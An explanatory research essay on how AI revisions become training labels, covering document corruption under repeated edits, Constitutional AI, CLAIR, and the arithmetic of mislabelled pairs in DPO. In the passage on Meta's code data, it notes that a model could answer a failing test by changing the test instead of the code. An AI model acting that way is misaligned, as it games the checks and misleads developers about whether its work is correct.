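Preferences are weak evidence of whether an editor has preserved a document's contents. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured preservation directly by asking a model for an edit and then for its reverse. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. Each request starts a new session, so the model can't look back at the original. A perfect editor would return the same ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

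The researchers built 310 such sets of documents and tasks in 52 fields, from recipes to crystallography, and wrote a program for each field to compare the contents. Reordering a list of ingredients doesn't lower the score, for instance, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it a lot. The table gives the average share of content that survived, and the share of runs in which the first edit and its reversal lowered the score by at least ten points.

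| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Large loss in first 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 77.2% |

After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost half of the content on average, and the best three had lost about a quarter. GPT-5.4 had kept only 58.7% of the content after 100 edits. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

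The models often made several clean edits and then lost ten to thirty points or more at once, so the decline was less steady than it looks from the averages. These large failures caused about 80% of the total damage. Most revision loops stop after a few rounds, so the last column is more relevant to training data than the loss after 20 edits. A light revision of a short answer should be safer than these tasks, which require extensive restructuring and include irrelevant documents as distractions.

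The problem was worse in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents with about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of those with about 10,000. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because nothing is obviously missing.

*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the Microsoft researchers' follow-up, describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that commercial products can add checks and specialised tools that reduce the damage. In the original experiments, basic tools for running code and handling files did not help. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% after 20 edits with these tools, compared with 71.5% without them.

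A newer model made few unwanted changes in single edits to Word documents. *WordEval* (2026) examined 59 files that Claude Opus 5 had edited incorrectly. In four files, the main fault was a change in the wrong place, and in one it was an unrequested change. In most of the others, the model attempted the requested edit but got a setting or the document's structure wrong.

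## How a bad revision becomes a wrong training label

Some published recipes use a judge, a test or an answer key to pick the better version before adding it to the training data, while others add the later version without checking whether it is better.

### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI uses revisions and preference labels in two separate stages. In the first, described earlier, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the revisions from all four rounds. Their 182,831 prompts gave about 731,000 revisions, which they mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

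The preference labels come from the second stage. The fine-tuned model writes two new responses to a prompt, and another model, the feedback model, reads both and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as being less harmful. Neither response is a revision of the other. The label is the probability that the feedback model gives to each option, which makes it a "soft" label. If $p$ is the probability that response A is better, and $d$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the loss is

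$$L = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$. For a label of 0.6, this happens when the rewards differ by about 0.41, and training reduces any larger difference. With a hard label, where $p = 1$, a larger difference always lowers the loss. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ is $p - \sigma(d)$, so when the two rewards are still equal, it is 0.5 for a hard label and 0.1 for a label of 0.6.

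Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. With that limit, a wrong label has at most a fifth of the effect of a hard one at the start of training.

Bad revisions can still do damage in this recipe, because the model trained on them writes the responses for the second stage. But the recipe never labels a revision as better than its draft.

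### Revisions that win by rule

Hugging Face's open version of the method marks every revision as chosen and its draft as rejected, which assumes that the revision is always better. The prompts come from an Anthropic dataset that includes many attempts to provoke bad behaviour. This makes the assumption more reasonable, since a refusal is usually better than instructions for a crime. But one of the prompts asks for some English swear words, and a plain answer may well be better than a lecture.

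The same post describes a second dataset, in which the revisions refuse bad requests sarcastically. For the prompt "Hispanic Word of the Day", the response includes the line "I bet you don't even know what it means to be Hispanic." The recipe's labelling rule would rank this response above a draft that simply offered a Spanish word.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta had human annotators compare responses from two models and rate how strongly they preferred one. They could then improve the preferred response by editing it themselves or telling the model what to change. This produced some sets of three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Annotators had compared the chosen and rejected responses directly. The edited response ranked first because someone had set out to improve the chosen one, which is better evidence than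 an automatic rewrite provides but still not a direct comparison.

People also make bad edits. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of annotators write feedback on model responses and another edit the responses to address it. Early on, editors often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. In the cases the researchers kept for training, these bad edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it, while good edits lengthened them by about 33.

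Wang and colleagues paired the bad edits, as rejected responses, with good edits of the same text. They also left out any draft that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, since editing could not meaningfully improve it. A revision loop without such a rule will also rewrite drafts like these, and if training assumes that revisions always help, it will label each rewrite an improvement.

For code, Meta generated about a million programming dialogues, ran each solution through syntax checks and tests written by the model, and returned failures to the model for revision. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the fine-tuning data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The model could also respond to a failure by changing the test instead of the code, so some passing solutions may still have been wrong.

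### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods for training a model to imitate revisions are often based on the assumption that the rewrite is better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built a dataset of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. One instance of Claude wrote the advice, and another, given the relevant section of Claude's constitution, rewrote it. The rewrite became the training target, and the published procedure has no step that compares it with the first version.

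Rewriting clearly helped on average. The trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests when the researchers left out the rewriting step and in about 1% when they included it. Some individual rewrites could still have been worse than the originals.

Anthropic was more careful with the documents it generated to teach Claude about the constitution. The reviser could copy a good document unchanged, and a later step scored each finished document and removed those that fitted the constitution poorly. This step can still keep a revision that is worse than its draft. If a draft deserves 9 out of 10 and its revision deserves 7, the revision passes a cut-off of 6. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5 to write, rewrite and score its documents, so the model may miss the same fault when scoring that it missed when rewriting.

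*Beyond Preferences* (2026) used a critique prompt to get a list of required changes to the answer. The prompt did not mention that the answer might need no changes. The researchers then fine-tuned a Mistral model on the revised answers.

Building imitation data can include a comparison step, however. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) starts with answers of uncertain quality, has a model write alternatives, and uses feedback comparing the two versions to decide whether to replace the original.

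Preference-training recipes are more likely to compare responses, though often these are not revisions. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that samples four separate answers to each prompt and has a judge score them from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response.

*Olmo 3* (2025) combines pairs labelled by model size, as described earlier, with pairs labelled by GPT judges. When its developers upgraded the judge and the set of models that wrote the responses, the trained model did no better than one trained on an older dataset, and sometimes worse, so they deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses. A good judge may therefore not be enough when two responses are close in quality, as a draft and its revision often are.

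*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, has a model revise an answer and then compare the revision with the previous version. The loop continues for up to ten rounds, but only while the model judges each revision to be better, so a revision of about the same quality ends it. The weakness is that the same model writes and judges the revisions. The initial answer may come from a public dataset, so in the first comparison the model may favour the revision simply because it wrote it.

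Checking the first answer against an answer key avoids labeling a bad revision as an improvement. *ReVISE* (2025) labels stopping as better than revising when the first answer is correct, and revising as better when it is wrong.

The Hugging Face recipe and the contrastive revisions of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, both from 2024, are the clearest cases of labeling a revision as better than its draft by assumption. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also cites work from 2024 that polished a model's output and used the result as the chosen response. Current practice inside the large laboratories is harder to establish. When Anthropic published Claude's new constitution in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to generate responses and rank possible responses, but it did not explain whether any of those rankings compare a revision with its draft.

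### How many labels are wrong

Suppose that a developer has a set of questions with known answers and marks every revision as chosen. With $A$ as the accuracy of the drafts, $H$ as the harm rate and $R$ as the recovery rate, the label is wrong for the share $AH$ of pairs that revision spoils and right for the share $(1-A)R$ that it repairs. Among the pairs where correctness changed, the mislabelled share is

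$$m = \frac{AH}{AH + (1-A)R}$$

Zhang did not train models on revised answers, but the counts from those experiments show what labels this rule would produce.

| Model and test | Harmful | Helpful | Mislabelled share ($m$) | Pairs with no change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 44 | 381 | 10.4% | 894 of 1,319 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 50 | 301 | 14.2% | 1,895 of 2,246 |
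| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 49 | 213 | 18.7% | 1,984 of 2,246 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 44 | 130 | 25.3% | 1,145 of 1,319 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 40 | 96 | 29.4% | 3,134 of 3,270 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 159 | 122 | 56.6% | 2,989 of 3,270 |

The two Llama models make an odd pair. They had the same recovery rate, and the larger one had a much lower harm rate, 5.4% compared with 19.1%. Yet the larger model would produce far more wrong labels, as a share of changed pairs. Dividing the wrong labels by the right ones separates the two causes:

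$$\frac{m}{1-m} = \frac{A}{1-A} \times \frac{H}{R}$$

The larger model's ratio of harm to recovery was 3.5 times lower, but its ratio of right to wrong drafts was 40 times higher, at 8.4 compared with 0.21.

If the two models swapped starting accuracies but kept their own rates, the larger model's mislabelled share would fall to 3% and the smaller model's would rise to 82%. The smaller model's drafts were also unusually poor compared with Meta's published score of 84.5%. If it had started at that score with the same rates, about three quarters of the labels on changed pairs would be wrong. In practice the rates would change too, but a low starting score clearly makes assumed labels look safer than they are.

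More than half of the changed pairs are mislabelled exactly when revision lowers accuracy, because harmful revisions then outnumber helpful ones. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and test, sometimes by a small margin. In those cases, a developer would have labelled more of the changed pairs correctly by always marking the draft as chosen.

A rise in accuracy is only weak evidence that the labels are right. Olmo gained 1.7 points on BoolQ, but 29.4% of the labels on its changed pairs would be wrong. The share of wrong labels also varies widely among newer models. In the system-design experiment by Hwang and colleagues, it would be 7% for GPT-6 Astra, which made one harmful revision and 14 helpful ones, and 47% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which made 15 harmful revisions and 17 helpful ones.

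### Pairs that do not differ

Most pairs in the table are ties, with the draft and revision both right or both wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had 186 pairs of right answers and 708 pairs of wrong ones, so 894 of its 1,319 labels would mark the revision as better when it was no more correct than the draft. Only 29% of its labels would mark a real correction. For Llama-3.1-70B, 3.7% of labels would mark a correction, and 4.9% would mark a revision as better when it had made a right answer wrong.

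With hard labels, ties count as much as real corrections at the start of DPO, when every pair has equal weight. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the revision wins 63% of the smaller model's pairs and 49% of the larger model's, but the assumed labels set both figures at 100%. With soft labels of 0.63 and 0.49, the smaller model's pairs would move training towards the revision much less, and the larger model's would have almost no effect.

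In a closely matching set of Zhang's results, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly kept its earlier answer 568 times. Such a tie is harmless if the revision repeats the draft word for word, because both get the same DPO score and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the revision gives the same answer in different words, training favours the new wording.

Revisions tend to share habits. Hugging Face found that its revisions could open with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", and added examples to the prompt to discourage this. Any such phrases left in the data would appear among the chosen responses but hardly ever among the rejected ones. When annotators pick at random between two equally good answers, their choices partly cancel out, but labels that assume the revision is better favour the same habits every time.

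Two answers that are both right or both wrong can still differ in quality, for example in how sound their reasoning is. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), researchers trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on pairs of mathematical answers sampled from a smaller model, and the model improved even when both answers in every pair were wrong. Across all four combinations of right and wrong answers, including one that preferred wrong answers to right ones, the best and worst results differed by only 1.1 points. A model therefore learns from more than the final answers in such pairs. Pairs that tie on correctness may still be useful for training, but the order in which a model wrote the two answers is a poor guide to which one reasons better.

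Meta avoided many ties by training only on pairs in which annotators had rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. A developer who assumes the revision is better has no such ratings to filter on.

### Why the errors stay hidden

When people label the data, their ratings show which pairs are doubtful. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five annotators rate each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better. It kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and removed the pair if even those were more than two steps apart. A judge's scores for each response also show which pairs are doubtful, since a label based on scores of 9 and 3 is clearly more likely to be right than one based on scores of 6 and 5.

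A pair with an assumed label consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It has no second opinion or score, so the 44 harmful revisions by Llama-3.1-8B would look just like the 381 helpful ones. The dataset can even seem unusually clean, because a rule that always picks the revision is perfectly consistent, whereas the labellers in the study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

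Testing the reward model on pairs kept out of its training would not reveal the problem if the same rule had labelled them. A reward model that had only learned to recognise revisions would get an almost perfect score. On Llama-3.1-70B's changed pairs, a reward model that always preferred the correct answer would agree with only 43% of the labels, and the developer might conclude that it was worse than guessing.

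Asking a model to compare the two versions would at least produce some disagreements with the assumed label, which could then be investigated. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) made this comparison for several of the Self-Refine tasks and found that models only slightly preferred their revisions to the earlier versions. In the dialogue task, the scores that models gave to successive revisions failed to rise steadily in 52.4% of cases. These results suggest that disagreements with the assumed label would have been frequent. They don't establish that the revisions were bad, because the same paper argues that models are poor at telling their better answers from their worse ones.

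Errors are even harder to find in imitation data, where each example usually contains only the prompt and the revised answer. Once the developer has deleted the draft, nobody can check whether the revision improved it.

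## What wrong labels do to preference training

A wrong label trains a model to prefer the worse of two responses, while correct labels on similar pairs counteract it. The damage therefore depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. If they are spread evenly across prompts, they mostly weaken what the correct labels teach. If they cluster on one kind of prompt, they can outnumber the correct labels there and teach the model to prefer worse responses.

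### Random errors

Suppose people would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a faulty labelling process then reverses a share $e$ of all labels at random. A label favours A if it did so originally and survived, or if it favoured B and the process reversed it. The probability of seeing a label for A is therefore

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that when some labels are reversed, DPO's best fit predicts $q$, the preference rate in the labels, instead of $p$, the true rate. If 30% of labels are reversed, a preference of 80% becomes 62%. Every preference moves towards 50%, but none crosses it as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, so DPO still ranks the better response higher.

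Wrong labels also shrink the margin, meaning the reward of A minus the reward of B. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that DPO's ideal margin is $\log(q/(1-q))$. For a clear-cut pair, where $p = 1$, this equals $\log((1-e)/e)$. It is 2.20 when 10% of labels are wrong, 0.85 at 30%, and zero at 50%. With no wrong labels, the ideal margin has no upper limit, so the model's margin keeps growing until training stops.

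The limit arises because DPO gives more weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions. Once the model's margin for A reaches 2.20, its predicted chance of A winning is 90%. Each correct label then has a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one a weight of 0.9, so one wrong label cancels nine correct ones. Liang and colleagues regard this weighting as risky, because a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction may be wrong.

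These results assume plenty of labels for each kind of comparison. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the model has to average over similar pairs. A model that memorises individual pairs will memorise the wrong labels too.

### A loss that corrects for random errors

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed how to remove this bias on average. If $L(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss with the label as it stands, and $L(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed, their corrected loss is

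$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w, y_l) - e\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

If a model favours the better response by a margin of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31 on a correct label and 1.31 on a wrong one. When the loss is corrected for 10% of labels being wrong, these become 0.19 and 1.44. Over nine correct labels and one wrong one, the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss if every label were correct, so the correction works without identifying the wrong labels.

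It requires a value for $e$, which must be below one half and the same for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest finding $e$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on pairs held out of training.

The correction can't restore the information that the wrong labels destroyed. In the proof, which covers a simplified class of models, the upper bound on the error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. When 30% of labels are wrong, the bound is 2.5 times as high as with clean labels, and a developer would need about six times as many pairs to bring it back down. At 40%, a developer would need 25 times as many.

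An older method, conservative DPO, uses soft labels. If the developer expects 10% of labels to be wrong, each chosen response gets a label of 0.9. This doesn't remove the bias, because the soft labels further weaken preferences that the wrong labels have already weakened. For a clear-cut pair, they lower the ideal margin from 2.20 to 1.52.

### Experiments with random errors

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) report an early experiment in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a small model, T5-Large, to summarise Reddit posts and reply in dialogues. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, which they grouped into four pairs. A much larger reward model supplied the correct labels.

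The researchers then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong in one of three ways. They reversed labels at random, made errors more likely when the two rewards were close, or added random noise to each reward before comparing them. They measured how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The formula for $q$ helps explain this, because the remaining signal is proportional to $1-2e$. Going from 10% to 20% wrong labels removes a quarter of that signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong. Holding the model closer to its starting point, a common precaution, did not reduce the damage.

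At the same error rate, all three kinds of error did similar harm. But in each case, as long as the overall error rate was below 50%, every pair was more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly. This isn't true when training assumes that revisions are always better, because every pair with a harmful revision is then labeled incorrectly.

Newer experiments confirm that corrections can work against random errors. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels reversed, then had GPT-5.1 compare each corrected method's outputs with ordinary DPO's. With 20% reversed, the model trained with Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss won 45% of comparisons and lost 13%, with the rest tied. With 40% reversed, it won 52% and lost 11%. Conservative DPO won only 14% and lost 36% with 20% reversed, as one might expect from a method that shrinks the margin further.

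In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) swapped 5% to 30% of the labels used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their method uses the model's current margin to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie, and adjusts the loss accordingly. With 5% of the labels swapped, the model trained this way won 66.9% of comparisons against one trained by DPO on the original labels, and with 30% swapped it won 61.9%.

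A baseline called rDPO fell from 49.4% to 26.9% in the same test. The name often refers to the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, but the description of the baselines credits it to another group, whose method controls for response length, so it is unclear which method produced this result.

In a test closer to revision data, the same researchers replaced up to 30% of the pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, much like a draft and a revision that are equally good. With 30% ties, their method scored 68.5% against DPO trained on the same data, while *RE-PO*, which doesn't treat all labels as equally reliable, scored 51.6%. Ordinary DPO seems to lose a good deal by treating ties as real preferences. Zhang's counts had a far higher share of ties on correctness than this test did.

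In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a higher error rate on a larger dataset. They scored responses to 1,000 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The benefit of adding data still followed roughly the same curve, but the points fitted it less closely.

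This isn't evidence that a third of the labels in a revision dataset could be wrong without much harm. The close fit describes the shape of the curve, not how good the models were. The errors were also mostly on pairs with similar rewards. Under the formula, a label is wrong 45% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. When a revision turns a right answer wrong, the difference in reward is large, and a label that assumes the revision is better is wrong every time.

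### Errors that depend on the prompt

Revision errors are spread unevenly, because a reviser can only spoil an answer that was right. Suppose the harm rate is 5% and the recovery rate is 35%, close to Llama-3.1-70B's rates on BoolQ. The developer has 1,000 easy prompts, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, which it gets right 20% of the time. The developer marks every revision as chosen.

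| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers made wrong | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Wrong answers made right | 35 | 280 | 315 |
| Mislabelled share of changed pairs | 56% | 3% | 15% |
| DPO's ideal margin for the right answer | −0.25 | 3.33 | 1.75 |

On the easy prompts, the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones, and the negative margin means that training favours the wrong answers. The overall figure of 15% doesn't show this because the hard prompts produce almost four fifths of the changed pairs. That figure would even seem better than ordinary human labelling, since Gao and colleagues cite a study in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong.

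More data would not help. When errors are random, a larger dataset makes the correct majority easier to detect. Here, wrong labels would still outnumber right ones: with ten times as many easy prompts, the developer would have 450 labels favouring wrong answers and 350 favouring right ones.

The model might still avoid the damage if it learned one general idea of correctness from both easy and hard prompts. In that case, 85% of the labels on changed pairs would support that idea, and what the model learned from the hard prompts could carry over to the easy ones. But a model can fit the labels better by treating easy and hard prompts differently, so training favors doing so. How differently it would treat them depends on the model and the data, and can't be determined from the arithmetic alone.

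The example also assumes the same harm and recovery rates for both groups. In practice these rates vary with prompt difficulty, sometimes a great deal, so a developer would need to measure them separately for different kinds of prompt.

### Where the robustness proofs stop applying

The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues assumes the same error rate everywhere. If the developer sets this rate to $\varepsilon$ but the true rate for some group of prompts is $e$, the expected loss for that group is

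$$\frac{(1-e-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{right}} + (e-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{wrong}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $L_{\text{right}}$ is the ordinary loss with the correct label and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ is the loss with the wrong label. If $e = \varepsilon$, only $L_{\text{right}}$ remains and the correction works as intended.

Correcting with the example's overall rate of 15% makes the results on easy prompts worse, because their ideal margin moves from −0.25 to −0.36, further in favour of the wrong answers. On the hard prompts, the correction is too strong, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no margin at which training should stop.

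The developer may not even find the 15%, because cross-validation would rely on held-out pairs with the same assumed labels, which hide the errors.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, consider labelling biased towards one side, such as by an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. They argue that one-sided errors are equivalent to random ones in preference training, because swapping the order of two responses also swaps the label.

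They recommend a symmetric loss, one for which the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant, $K$. If a share $e$ of labels is wrong, the expected loss is

$$(1-e)\,L_{\text{right}} + e\,(K - L_{\text{right}}) = (1-2e)\,L_{\text{right}} + eK$$

The second term is fixed, so wrong labels only scale down the first term, and the best model stays the same. This holds if $e$ is the same for all pairs and below one half. On the easy prompts, though, $1-2e$ is −0.125. Because this is negative, ranking those pairs wrongly lowers the loss.

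Their formal result assumes constant error rates below 50%, but their own example violates this assumption. The annotator in the example always prefers GPT-4's response, so the label is wrong every time that response is worse and never otherwise. Labels that assume the revision is always better follow the same pattern, because they are wrong every time the revision is worse than the original.

Qu and colleagues come closer to covering revision errors because in their theory the error rate can differ from pair to pair. They prove that suitable weights can recover the result of training on clean labels. In the proof, the weights come from a separate set of correctly labelled comparisons, which a developer relying on assumed labels would not have.

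The proof also requires both labels to be possible for every pair. If the text shows which response is the revision, that response is always labeled better, so the opposite label never appears and reweighting can't recover it.

To avoid needing clean labels, their practical method checks whether the model's preference stays the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. A model that always prefers the revision would easily pass this check. Their experiments used only random errors, so they did not test this case.

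Other methods look for labels that conflict with the model's preferences. Liang and colleagues reduce the weight of a pair when the conflict is very strong, and Cho, Ahn and Yun can reverse the label. These methods measure the conflict by the DPO margin, which starts at zero for every pair, whatever the model's accuracy. The margin mainly reflects what the model has learned from the labels so far, including the wrong ones. These methods may therefore miss many wrong labels on easy prompts, even if the model already gets 90% of those prompts right.

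### Learning the marks of revision

Even if most revisions were good, a model trained on assumed labels could learn to recognise revisions without learning what makes a response better. Revisions share features, such as stock phrases, extra warnings or greater length, that predict the label.

Training on the same 2,000 prompts could strongly favor a reward model that detects revisions over one that scores quality. Revision changed the correctness of only 370 answers, and the other 1,630 pairs were ties. Suppose the tied responses are equally good and a reward model scores only quality. It can do no better than chance on the ties, and 15% of the labels on the changed pairs are wrong, so its average loss can't fall below 0.64, barely better than the 0.69 from guessing. If every revision contained some telltale phrase, a reward model that detected only that phrase could bring the loss close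 to zero.

Once the model had learned to prefer the style of revisions, it would learn little more about quality from the pairs, since pairs that a model already ranks in the labelled order have little weight in training. This might limit the damage from harmful revisions, as the model would learn a style instead of wrong answers. But it would also learn little from the helpful revisions, and it would use the style where nobody wanted it. If revisions usually added a warning, for example, the trained model might start adding warnings to recipes.

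Real revisions leave less reliable marks than this, and a light edit may leave none. A model would probably learn a mixture of quality and style. The risk of learning style is greatest when most pairs are tied in quality, because only style separates the responses in a tied pair.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested a similar problem using reply length. They trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and reversed some labels either at random or by length to make the labels favour shorter replies. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly. Dr.DPO is an existing method designed to tolerate unreliable labels, and GAPO is the researchers' own.

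| Method and type of error | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr.DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr.DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

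Reversing 10% of labels based on length damaged DPO more than reversing 40% at random. Dr.DPO performed well with random errors, but with 20% or more of the labels reversed based on length, it did worse than both DPO and guessing. So a method's performance with random errors is a poor guide to how well it will handle errors that follow a visible pattern.

GAPO did better, though it also fell to 52.0%. It makes a small change to the model that weakens its preferences on average, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most. In a test with 20% random label errors, the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights had 30.1% wrong labels, so most labels in that group were still correct.

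The exact figures need some caution. DPO did slightly better with 20% of labels reversed by length than with 10%, and the table has no margins of error. Pythia-2.8B is also a small, old model. But with 10% of labels wrong, the results for random and length-based errors differ by more than ten points, which is hard to explain by chance.

This experiment reproduces one part of the revision problem: a surface feature that predicts the wrong labels. It leaves out the link with difficulty, and its labels began as real human comparisons. Labels that assume every revision is better could be worse, because a feature that revision adds might match the label on every pair, while length matched it only on some. They could also be better if most of the revisions were improvements.

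Similar failures occur outside language models. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested preference training on simulated control tasks, with label errors that depended on features of the behaviours being compared. Existing methods for finding wrong labels were poor at detecting these errors, and in some settings a leading noise-resistant method performed much worse.

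## What happened to models trained on revisions

The best evidence for treating every revision as an improvement comes from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GPT-4-turbo's light revisions of the Llama model's answers, marking every revision as the preferred answer. They call this data method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).

Three other datasets used the same 32,000 prompts for comparison. In one, GPT-4-turbo judged which of two Llama answers was better. Another used already-judged answers from a mixture of other models, and about 80% of the winners came from models weaker than Llama. The last paired Llama's answer with one that GPT-4-turbo had written from scratch and always marked GPT-4-turbo's as chosen, so it also relied on assumed labels.

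The main test was MixEval-Hard, 988 difficult questions with known answers, on which Llama started at 41.45%. The researchers made 18 training passes through each dataset and tested the model after each one. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, at the best of the 18 checkpoints. APO-zero and APO-down are loss functions the researchers designed.

| Chosen response | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Imitating the chosen response |
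|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.95 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |
| The better of two Llama answers | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| The better of two answers by other models | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |

The best CLAIR run gained 7.65 points and closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo wrote the revisions, but the answers it wrote from scratch did much worse as chosen responses. This supports the researchers' argument that a model learns more from a pair of responses that differ mainly in quality.

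The figure of 7.65 is somewhat inflated because it is the highest score among 18 checkpoints on the same test, which averaged 2.93. On a second set of MixEval-Hard questions, the best CLAIR run gained 5.95 points and the best run trained on judged Llama answers gained 5.35.

Judged pairs did better on LC-AlpacaEval 2.0, with a best gain of 7.63 points compared with 5.08 for CLAIR. In this benchmark, a GPT-4 judge compares open-ended responses, and a statistical correction is meant to remove the advantage of longer ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because it has known answers, and they found a possible flaw in the length correction. But LC-AlpacaEval is closer to what a writing-assistant developer would care about.

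More than half of CLAIR's gain, about 40 of the 76 extra correct answers, came from the 267 TriviaQA questions, where Llama's score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. A small model is unlikely to learn that many new facts from this kind of training, so part of the gain probably came from how it presented facts it had already learned. On the 231 questions from MMLU, which tests academic subjects, Llama's score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. MMLU scores also fell in the best runs on the other three datasets, so the revisions may not be the cause.

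### What the revisions changed

In the paper's example pair, the user asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of restaurants. Besides correcting the miscount described earlier, the revision removes a closing question to the user and adds that the example reflects Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which has nothing to do with the table. Both versions call the example highly relevant. The label on this pair is right, but training on it favours the padding along with the correction. Llama's responses grew by an average of 520 characters in the best CLAIR run and 484 in the matching run on judged Llama answers, so revision isn't the only source of padding.

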